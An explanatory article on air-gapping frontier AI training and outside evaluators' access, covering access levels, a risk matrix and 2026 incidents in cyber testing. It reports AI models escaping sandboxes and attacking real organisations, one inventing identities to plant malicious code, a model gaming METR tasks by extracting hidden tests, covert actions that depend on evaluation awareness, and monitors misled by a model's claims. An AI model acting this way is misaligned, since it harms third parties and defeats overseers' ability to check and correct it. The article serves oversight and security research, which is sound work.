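# Air-gapped frontier AI training and access for outside evaluators

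## Air gaps and the access outside testers need

An air gap physically separates a computer system from all outside networks, so that data enters or leaves only by a controlled transfer, such as on a drive that staff inspect and carry by hand. Operators of critical facilities use air gaps to keep attackers from reaching control systems. In 2026, after AI models under test broke into the systems of outside organisations, members of the public began to ask why the companies that build the most capable models do not air-gap their training computers.

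An air gap would shut out remote attackers, but it would also shut out outside evaluators, the people and organizations who test a developer's models and check its safety claims without being its employees. Both rely on the developer's network connections. An attacker with a stolen password or knowledge of a software flaw could use those connections to reach a model from anywhere, and evaluators use them to do their work.

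### What the gap would protect

A thief would want the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes them as the product of algorithms, curated data and vast amounts of computing, stored in one or more files. Anyone who copies the files can run the model. Training also produces checkpoints, copies of the weights saved along the way, and a late checkpoint may be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. Both are stored on or near the training cluster, the large group of linked processors that does the training.

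Some digital secrets can stay offline permanently. OpenAI gave the examples of root certificate authorities, which anchor the system browsers use to verify websites, and "cold wallets" for storing cryptocurrency. Model weights are different because nearly all their usefulness comes from being online. Customers send requests to servers that hold them, and researchers need them on research machines to develop the next model. For this reason, OpenAI called "airgap" an underspecified term for AI services. It preferred "flexible network isolation", in which AI systems can work apart from the internet while administrators keep a carefully designed way in.

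An air gap around training fully protects the weights only until release. After that, a copy has to be on connected servers, where outsiders can test it. Isolation and outside testing conflict most before release, when a test result can still change the release decision, and for models that a company uses only in-house. A developer could carry a checkpoint across the gap to a connected test server, but the checkpoint would then be exposed there.

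A one-way link, or data diode, falls between a full air gap and an ordinary connection. It is hardware that physically allows data to flow in only one direction. The security entrepreneur Erik Vaughan recommends diodes where data must leave a critical network, according to Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*, a Czech trade-press report. He points to the US nuclear regulator, which requires either a diode or an air gap between reactor safety systems and outside communications. A diode suits a reactor that only has to report its readings, but it is a poor fit for model testing because even the simplest test sends questions in and brings answers out. With a diode pointing outward, an evaluator could receive results, but someone inside would have to load and run the test.

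### Keeping intruders out and keeping the model in

Isolation can serve two aims, which discussions of air gaps often confuse. One is to keep intruders from stealing or tampering with the weights, which was the focus of OpenAI's 2024 proposals. The other is to contain the model. Developers now train models to act as agents with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and a model with those tools can damage other people's systems.

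Offline training serves the second aim. The model cannot reach the live internet during training, although staff may still reach the cluster over a network. OpenAI announced the practice for its frontier models in October 2026, following what Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, called a series of incidents. In the announcement, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI notes that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training. A month later, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI explained that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, meaning a model's own tendency to behave as its developers intend, so it relies on security and sandboxing during research.

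A sandbox, a software environment that limits what a program inside it can do and reach, is a weaker barrier than an air gap. In July 2026 OpenAI models under test escaped an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection and took over servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Computertrends, Vaughan concluded that the environment was isolated by a software setting on a shared cloud machine, with no physical disconnection, and that the models got around this setting through one overlooked internal service.

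A cluster whose models cannot reach the internet may still be open to a thief who holds an employee's credentials. Blocking the model's outgoing traffic also need not affect an evaluator's login, so offline training can in principle leave remote testing intact. A full air gap rules out remote testing because it blocks all remote access, including by the company's own researchers. The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told *Fortune* that air-gapping would require research teams to be on site at data centres around the world, according to the technology site Lowyat.NET in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* (2026). He questioned whether the added security would be worth it. Under a full air gap, outside evaluators would also have to work on site. No frontier developer is publicly known to train behind a full air gap.

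### Who the outside testers are

Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test unreleased models by agreement with the developer. They want to know what a model could do if misused or acting on its own, and whether it would deceive the people in charge of it. Government institutes, mainly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), look for risks to public safety and national security, and also try to break the developer's safeguards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes several versions of their safety filters, with details of how the filters work, so that the institutes could find weaknesses more accurately.

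Regulators want to know whether the developer has met its legal duties. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not define the term in detail. Academics want to understand how models work and to replicate published results. Their work can uncover problems that nobody had thought to test for. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that earlier users had overlooked.

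These groups often have little time. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock and colleagues note.

### Three levels of access

What testers can find out depends on how much of the model they can see. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. Black-box access means seeing only the model's outputs, grey-box access means seeing or changing some of its internals, and white-box access means seeing all of them, including the weights. Charnock and colleagues turn these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine depth of model access with background information and time.

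| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries before release; checkpoints; versions without refusal training; the model's written reasoning; safety filters on or off | System prompt, summary of training topics, statements about internal test results, list and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over sampling, output probabilities and filter responses | Adds tool configurations and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
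| AL3 (white-box) | Adds full access to activations, gradients and safety filters, and fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines | Adds dataset contents, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Below AL1, an evaluator can use only the commercial product, after release and with its safeguards running. If that product refuses a request, such as one for help with a cyberattack, the model may lack the dangerous skill or may just have been trained to decline. AL1 lets the evaluator put the same request to a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse. The filters can also be off, and the evaluator can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes while working toward an answer. This access makes it much easier to tell refusal from inability.

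AL2 adds fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, chosen set of examples. Evaluators can use it to check whether a capability that seems absent comes back after a little training. The test is realistic because some developers let customers fine-tune their models, and someone who stole the weights could do the same.

At AL3 the evaluator can read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. One test trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on those numbers. The probe can detect signs that the model is underperforming on purpose, even when its answers show none. Charnock and colleagues class activations as grey-box access in their general taxonomy but don't list them under AL2, so in practice this test begins at AL3.

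They match AL1 to the Code's phrase "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art", and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. This is their interpretation, based on public information about what companies have allowed. They consider AL2 clearly achievable for frontier companies today. They are more cautious about AL3, and report that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed commercial model.

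### The case for seeing inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest early statement of the case for deep access. Much of its argument concerns the limits of querying. An evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs a language model accepts. One harmful answer proves that a failure exists, but a run of harmless answers is much weaker evidence that none does. If a failure occurs on one random query in a million, an evaluator who sends 100,000 random queries has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.999999^100,000 ≈ 0.905). Evaluators search more cleverly than that, but their choice of inputs then depends on their guesses about where the failures are.

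White-box access lets evaluators direct their search for failures. Gradients measure how the output would shift if any number in the system changed slightly, so an evaluator can use them to work out which change to an input brings the model closer to failing. An evaluator can also change the activations directly, which is called a latent-space attack, and find failures that are hard to trigger with any particular wording. Casper and colleagues add that researchers created several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 by using white-box access to an open model and then transferring the attacks.

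Internal access can also supply evidence that a problem is absent. In the paper's example, an auditor suspects that a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. Querying the model can only produce examples of even-handed answers. If a classifier with access to the model's internal representations could not predict whether the user had said they were conservative or liberal, the auditor would have much stronger evidence that the model does not pander in this way. Such tools are imperfect by the paper's own account, and a thorough analysis of how a large model works remains an open problem.

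None of this requires a copy of the weights to leave the developer. Casper and colleagues call access "de facto white-box" when auditors can run any process they like on the model but cannot copy its parameters.

Another argument has become prominent since 2024. Models can now tell when they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results are misleading. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, which works on AI auditing, brings together the evidence.

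Apollo and OpenAI jointly ran the most direct experiment, on the model o3. They edited the model's reasoning as it worked and counted covert actions, in which a model secretly acts against what its overseers want. Removing passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test raised the rate of covert action from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. So o3 took fewer covert actions because it believed it was being tested, or at least because its reasoning contained text expressing that belief.

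Reading the chain of thought will not always reveal a model's awareness that it is being tested. In Anthropic's study of its model Mythos Preview, the model mentioned being in a test in 0.8% of cases, while probes and a tool that translates activations into words found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations associated with test awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat.

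Apollo Research concludes from this that evaluators should assume test awareness is always present, and that they need access to activations, fine-tuning and a way to suppress that awareness during tests. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from the access it asks for. Its evidence also supports a somewhat narrower conclusion. The o3 experiment required editing reasoning text, which ordinary black-box access does not allow but which falls well short of full white-box access. The Anthropic findings do depend on activations, but they came from the developer's own staff.

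### How far outputs alone can go

A practical objection to these arguments is that much useful testing needs only outputs. Google made a version of this objection in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call Google's claim unsubstantiated, but the objection has better support than Google gave it. Charnock and colleagues argue that black-box testing can identify dangerous capabilities and ways around safeguards before release while keeping security strong. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models compete well with white-box ones, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks. Gradients help less with text than with images because words cannot change by tiny amounts, as pixels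 can.

The objection is strongest when a test shows a danger. If a model completes a serious cyberattack in a simulation, evaluators don't need its activations to know that it can. The objection is weak when the developer claims that a danger is absent, and weaker still when the claim is about what a model would choose to do when it doesn't recognise a test. Evaluators could sensibly use black-box tests to establish what a model can do and reserve deeper access for checking claims that it is safe. The case for deep access is persuasive for those claims, even though outsiders have had little chance to show what they could find with it.

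A full air gap would end remote testing at every access level, since even an AL1 (black-box) test needs prompts to go in and answers to come out. If evaluators have to come to the machines anyway, deeper access may become easier to justify, because Charnock and colleagues count on-site work among the ways to reduce the risks of white-box testing.

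## Remote testing and the attack paths it opens

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, is an example of how outside testing usually works now. OpenAI gave METR access through an API, a network interface that let METR send tasks to the model and receive its answers without holding the model's weights.

METR could reach two versions of the model, the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, "railfree" is another name for "helpful-only", and the system-level guardrails are off as well. METR could also read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also gave METR a setup guide for its Codex harness, the software that lets the model run commands and see their results.

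OpenAI also answered a written questionnaire, which came from a pilot earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers on the key claims. METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text before METR published it. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it depends on companies for access and for tokens, the units in which they meter a model's use.

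SecureBio also had access to several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's system card lists further tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research. At least four outside groups, including METR, therefore had some form of access to the model.

### What would survive an air gap

METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating, by which it meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbade. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

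METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, partly because of other benchmark scores OpenAI shared and partly because of the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

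If OpenAI had kept its only copy of the model behind an air gap, METR would have lost access to both versions, since it reached both through the API. METR could have seen the raw chain of thought only in transcripts that OpenAI's staff brought out after running prompts inside. It could not have followed up a strange answer with another question, and would have had to trust that the transcripts were complete.

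With an air gap, OpenAI could still have handed over its questionnaire answers, benchmark scores and accounts of internal incidents, and the confidentiality agreement does not depend on a network. METR could still have used the harness guide, but only to prepare software for someone else to run. It might have reached much the same overall judgement, because it was already relying on OpenAI's scores. But it could not have discovered the cheating itself, and the cheating was its reason for distrusting any single time-horizon figure.

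Reviewing documents is more useful than this example suggests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in order to estimate the worst case. Few organisations have the infrastructure to repeat this work, so outside assessors instead spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results. Their comments led to changes in the final procedure, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Assessors could do this kind of review while the model stayed fully isolated.

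However, reviewers can judge only the tests that the developer chose to run. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that methodology review cannot catch errors that emerge only when someone runs the test. Re-running tests often catches them, as its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) explains, because outsiders may find coding mistakes or discover that small changes in a prompt alter the result.

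### Three ways to reach an isolated model

For an outside test to reach a model behind an air gap, the model, the tester or the test has to cross the gap.

Copying the model out of the air-gapped cluster is the easiest option for testers. The developer puts a checkpoint on a connected server and offers access through an API. METR could have run its June evaluation this way without changes. Nothing has to travel back across the gap, so an intruder on the test server gains no route into the training cluster. But the connected server then holds a full set of the weights that the air gap was meant to protect.

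Encryption only partly solves this. OpenAI now encrypts checkpoints of GPT-6 Astra, a later and more capable model, and has tightened access to them, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A thief can do little with an encrypted file, but the server ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone with a working login can use the running model. Testers also have to trust that they received the right copy. SecureBio reported results for a checkpoint that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate", and an outsider with API access cannot easily confirm this.

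Bringing testers on site keeps the weights where they are. Testers can also ask follow-up questions and may see records that no API offers. METR wrote in its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that an ordinary pre-release test cannot show whether models are merely learning to evade their monitors, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 that give four assessors this kind of access, though without an air gap.

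On-site testers give up their own equipment and much of their privacy, since the developer decides who enters and can watch them work. They also need far more time. Apollo Research's part of the November programme occupies six people for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A university group could rarely spare that many people. The developer gives up some secrecy, because a visitor learns how the company trains its models and can remember it after leaving.

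Outside evaluators can test an air-gapped model by sending the test in as code, so the weights stay on site and the evaluators don't have to travel. The evaluators package the tasks, the harness and a scoring program. The developer's staff inspect the package, carry it across the gap, run it and carry the results out. This requires the developer to run outside software on its isolated machines, and malicious code hidden in the package could tamper with the model or its records. Careful inspection reduces that risk but takes time.

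The tester gives up more, because it can't change the test halfway through, may have to show the developer its questions, and has to trust that staff ran the package on the right model and returned every result. METR's experience with cheating shows how misleading a score alone would be. A scoring program that missed the exploits would have reported an inflated score, and METR would have had no way to correct it. Full transcripts would therefore have to leave the site too. OpenAI's published contract excerpts class the outputs of unreleased models as confidential information, so each batch of transcripts would need its own approval and protection.

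A developer can use different methods for different models. If a model is about to be released, the developer could copy it out of the air-gapped network, since it will soon run on connected servers anyway. On-site work and packaged tests make more sense for early checkpoints and models the company means to keep in-house.

### The RUSI taskforce

The risk a remote connection adds depends on what it lets the tester see and do. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, set up a taskforce to map those risks and published its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), in May 2026. The report draws mainly on three online workshops held between October and December 2025. The workshops and individual consultations involved 39 experts, including AI engineers, evaluators, security specialists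 and staff of frontier developers.

Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions and for controls that fit the type of test. Their conclusions don't show the bias towards restriction that a reader might expect, given that Google supported the project and decides how much access outsiders get to its own models. The report carries a notice that its views are not necessarily Google's.

The report covers only closed models and access by evaluation companies or independent researchers. It excludes government regulators and law enforcement, so its ratings are of little use for judging access by an inspector with legal powers. It describes some of the threats as hypothetical because they were inferred from the design of current models, without a known incident. It also concentrates on human attackers and accidents and mostly sets aside misbehaviour by the model itself, so the ratings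 do not cover incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

Hurel and colleagues define seven risk categories:

- Model theft: an adversary acquires a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which means training another model on the first one's answers.
- Capability reconstruction: an adversary learns enough about the training methods and data to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation: an adversary alters the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor, and the change affects everyone who uses it afterwards.
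- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone tricks the model into ignoring its safety training, without changing the model.
- Accidental exposure: someone reveals sensitive material by mistake.
- Credential compromise: an adversary obtains a tester's login.
- Access persistence: a tester's access still works after the agreed period, and an adversary exploits it.

They treat weaponisation, the use of a model's abilities to do real-world harm, as a possible outcome of the others.

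Few of the report's examples involve evaluators, as it acknowledges. For credential compromise, it cites thieves who stole access tokens from a sales chatbot and used them to take Salesforce customers' data. The closest case to outside testing is Meta's LLaMA, whose weights leaked after Meta shared the model with approved researchers. The example of access persistence doesn't fit the report's definition well, because it was an accidental exposure in which a contractor left a folder of guidance for training Anthropic's models open to the public. The categories are plausible, but the report has little evidence of how often outside testing leads to any of them.

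### The Access–Risk Matrix

The report's main product is a matrix that sets types of access against types of risk. Hurel and colleagues define seven types of access in a table, and repeat that number when they introduce the matrix and in their conclusion. Their summary gives six, which appears to be an error. The matrix has eight rows because it rates training data and evaluation data separately.

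Reading internals means inspecting weights and activations, and writing to them means changing them, for example by fine-tuning. Configuration covers system prompts and settings. Environment and scaffolding are the tools, network connections and API credentials around the model.

| Access type | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
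|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query and inference | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals (read) | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals (write) | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
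| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Environment and scaffolding | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Compute and inference infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues define these severity ratings by how much the access contributes to the threat. "High" means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and that the attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps substantially, and "low" means that it helps only indirectly or to a limited extent. The ratings don't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. Jailbreaking a model through queries and stealing its weights through read access are both rated "high", although the theft would usually be far worse.

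Some of the authors' general findings match the table better than others. They rank write access as the riskiest type, and it does have the most "high" ratings, with four. They rank queries and evaluation data as the least risky overall, yet configuration has no "high" ratings. They also conclude that credential compromise amplifies threats across every access type, but the table marks it as not applicable to environment and scaffolding. That row includes API credentials, and an earlier table in the report lists credential compromise as a risk there.

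The paper describes the ratings as indicative and open to reclassification. Because of gaps like these, the matrix works better as a checklist for planning a particular test than as a ranking of access types.

### From a query to a stolen model

METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol belongs mostly in the row for query and inference. Researchers disagree on how to classify even this simple access. Hurel and colleagues adopt the levels AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues, but place raw chain of thought at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues allow it at AL1.

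Someone with a working API key can use this access to copy some of the model's abilities without obtaining its weights. A dishonest employee of the evaluator could misuse the key, or an outsider could steal it. The key gives its holder the model's answers, perhaps with its raw reasoning, and in some tests also logits, the scores from which the model calculates how likely each possible next word is. The thief writes a program to send the model a very large and varied set of prompts and store the replies, then trains a second model to imitate them. Logits make the imitation easier because they carry more information than the chosen word alone.

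Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used OpenAI's models in this way. OpenAI alleged abuse of its API, not a break-in.

The matrix rates theft through queries as "medium". That seems too low for distillation, which requires queries, and too high for direct theft of the weights, which queries do not normally allow. The rating averages the two attacks because the report classes both as model theft.

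The report proposes technical, procedural and contractual controls against theft. The developer can restrict the key to the agreed evaluation and watermark outputs, which leaves a statistical trace that may later identify them in another model's training data. Together, the developer and evaluator can log and review sessions, screen staff and agree on how long the evaluator may keep transcripts. Their contract can require the evaluator to destroy the data afterwards. Under capability reconstruction, the report adds two measures that apply directly to distillation: a review of query patterns and a ban on collecting outputs in the way distillation requires.

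Reviewing query patterns is probably the most useful of these. Someone copying a model needs many answers across a broad range of topics, while an evaluator usually runs a defined set of tasks, so their queries should look different in the logs. A watermark can't prevent theft, though it may prove it afterward, and a contract doesn't bind someone who has stolen the key.

However, logging can conflict with what testers need. OpenAI has given some of them "zero-data retention", meaning the developer does not store their prompts or the answers. This helps testers keep their questions private from the developer, but it also leaves the developer with no record of them to review. Automatic limits on the number of requests would avoid some of the conflict because they require only a count.

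An air gap would stop remote distillation, but only while the model stayed isolated. Once the developer sells access to the model, every customer has the same basic means of copying it as an evaluator. Shutting out evaluators therefore protects against distillation for the weeks before release, or for longer if the developer never releases the model.

### How safe is black-box access?

Hurel and colleagues describe the threats as "more of a gradient" than a simple split between safe black-box access and dangerous white-box access. They argue that an attacker can use low-risk access as a step towards something more serious.

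In April 2026, a handful of users in a private Discord chat gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic had limited access to about 40 companies, but the group reached the model on the day it was announced, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's access, together with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices, to guess where the model was. The group had reportedly been using the model ever since, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared.

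Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its core systems, according to The Next Web. Nobody reported a theft of weights. The case shows that people without permission can reach a restricted model through a third party's connection, even with no access to the model's internals. An air gap around Anthropic's training cluster would not have stopped the people in this case, because they were using a copy that was already online. The contractor was not described as an evaluator, so the case is not evidence that outside testing caused a breach.

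The number of people with access may matter as much as how much access each person has. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies had probably been able to use Mythos, which made a leak nearly inevitable. An evaluation team is much smaller, so by this reasoning a developer takes less risk by admitting a few testers before release than by giving dozens of companies early access.

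Testers can also receive models with fewer safeguards than customers get. A thief with METR's login to the railfree GPT-5.6 Sol would not have needed to jailbreak it, because it no longer refused dangerous requests. The RUSI matrix uses a single row for queries to both normal and railfree models. Under the report's own definitions, the "medium" rating for weaponisation looks too low for a railfree model. This is the best reason to doubt that black-box access is automatically safe, and the arrangement is among the most ordinary in outside testing.

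The risk still rises sharply when access could expose the weights. A developer that discovers a stolen login can cancel it, leaving the thief with only the answers already collected, but it can't cancel a stolen copy of the weights. Hurel and colleagues propose protecting logins with hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically, and regular checks for dormant accounts. These measures suit thefts that the developer can stop by cancelling a login, and they would make a railfree model much safer to test remotely without disconnecting it. Access that could expose the weights needs stronger protection because the developer may be unable to contain the damage after a theft.

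## Incidents at outside cyber-testing sites in 2026

Evaluators can lose control of a model they are testing even if their logins stay safe. In a cybersecurity evaluation, testers give a model tools and ask it to break into a practice network. If that network has an open connection to the internet, the model may attack a real organisation instead. In the first seven months of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta attacked real organisations during tests at two outside partners, the UK's AISI and the company Irregular.

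Irregular is a Tel Aviv firm that builds simulated company networks and tests how well models can attack them. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and in September 2025 it raised $80 million at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery.

### An open connection at Irregular

Anthropic began searching its records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, as described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The six runs affected three organisations, and all six involved an environment that Irregular operated. The exercises were "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model has to retrieve a secret piece of data from another machine. Anthropic told each model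 in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Neither company noticed until July.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and continued after it had identified the company as real in its reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model compromised a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. All three models were running without the filters that normally block cyber misuse.

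On 9 September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems in January. The first search had missed it, and staff found it in August while assembling transcripts for an outside investigation by METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. All four incidents took place in evaluations built by the same partner.

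Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, since the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. By September it thought it had trusted those statements too much. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points within the incident, with clearer evidence that the internet was real, and the model still took harmful actions, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection, though it still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

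Other developers had also used Irregular's environment. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 4 August 2026) reported that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website whose name matched a fictional target. OpenAI attributed the internet access to a misconfiguration in Irregular's environment. A day later, Meta gave the same cause for a break-in by one of its own models, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had changed the other company's internal systems.

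Google's case became public last. Its Gemini model had broken into the systems of three companies in May, again during a test that Irregular ran. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a log of such incidents, quotes the *Journal* as reporting that Google had known since July but didn't think the break-ins warranted disclosure, because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company. Anthropic's later experiments give a reason to be wary of that argument, because when its researchers re-ran the internal model that had stopped on its own, the model carried on with the attack in most of the new runs.

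Adding up the developers' figures would not give a reliable number of victims. Irregular found that the clash between a fictional name and a real domain had affected several of its customers, so more than one developer may have counted the same website.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* plays the events down, attributing the issue to a single evaluation scenario and putting the frequency at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. But Anthropic's first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that several break-ins with a shared root cause are still separate incidents. Irregular gave no total. The Record reported in early August that Irregular had declined to say whether any other clients were affected.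 The Google case emerged six weeks later.

### Deliberate internet access at UK AISI

UK AISI, by contrast, had deliberately left the internet connection open. It wanted to test models under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, so it let them download tools and switched off the developers' cyber filters. This had been common practice, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

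AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, for 122 runs in total. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win over its maintainers. A person spotted the code and rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

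AISI, which had designed and run the tests itself, identified several faults in its set-up. It had not told the models what internet use was allowed. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the model to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI also had no real-time monitoring designed for the tests. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff contained the incident within about an hour.

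The dates show how differently the two sites performed at detection.

| Models and test site | When the tests ran | When the developer learned | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at Irregular, first three incidents | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic at Irregular, fourth incident | January | August | 9 September |
| OpenAI at Irregular | Not stated | 29 July | 4 August |
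| Meta at Irregular | Not stated | Late July | 5 August |
| Google at Irregular | May | Late July | 18 September |
| Anthropic and OpenAI at UK AISI | 25–28 July | 3 August (OpenAI) | 4 August |

AISI discovered its own incident within three days. Incidents at Irregular went unnoticed for months, until Anthropic found them in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, argued that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have detected the break-ins.

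### Anthropic's halt and its conditions for resuming

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. The internal pause was brief, and external tests had resumed by 31 August, the date of Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Outside partners therefore could not run cyber tests on Anthropic's unreleased models for up to five and a half weeks. During that time, the halt had much the same effect on outside scrutiny in this field as an air gap would have.

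As a condition of resuming testing, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The practices apply in full when a partner runs cyber tests with its own harness, sandbox or agents.

By default, the partner must run each test in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the model's API, and the partner must keep the API keys outside it. Someone must verify this configuration before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the partner to work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its agreed scope.

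The partner should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the real test. The model first examines the configuration and then tries to escape, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The partner should also check that the exercise has a solution, because models often look for other ways to finish when a target is offline or a task is impossible, as AISI's faulty prompts had shown.

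Each prompt has to state which targets and actions are allowed, and it should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which still applies if someone has left a connection open. If the prompt instead says "You do not have internet access," that statement is false when a connection is open, and it gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

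During the test, a monitor has to follow the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and must end the exercise and alert a person if the model exceeds the agreed scope. Anthropic's September experiments suggest that reading the reasoning is not enough. One monitor that reviewed reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. The company's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

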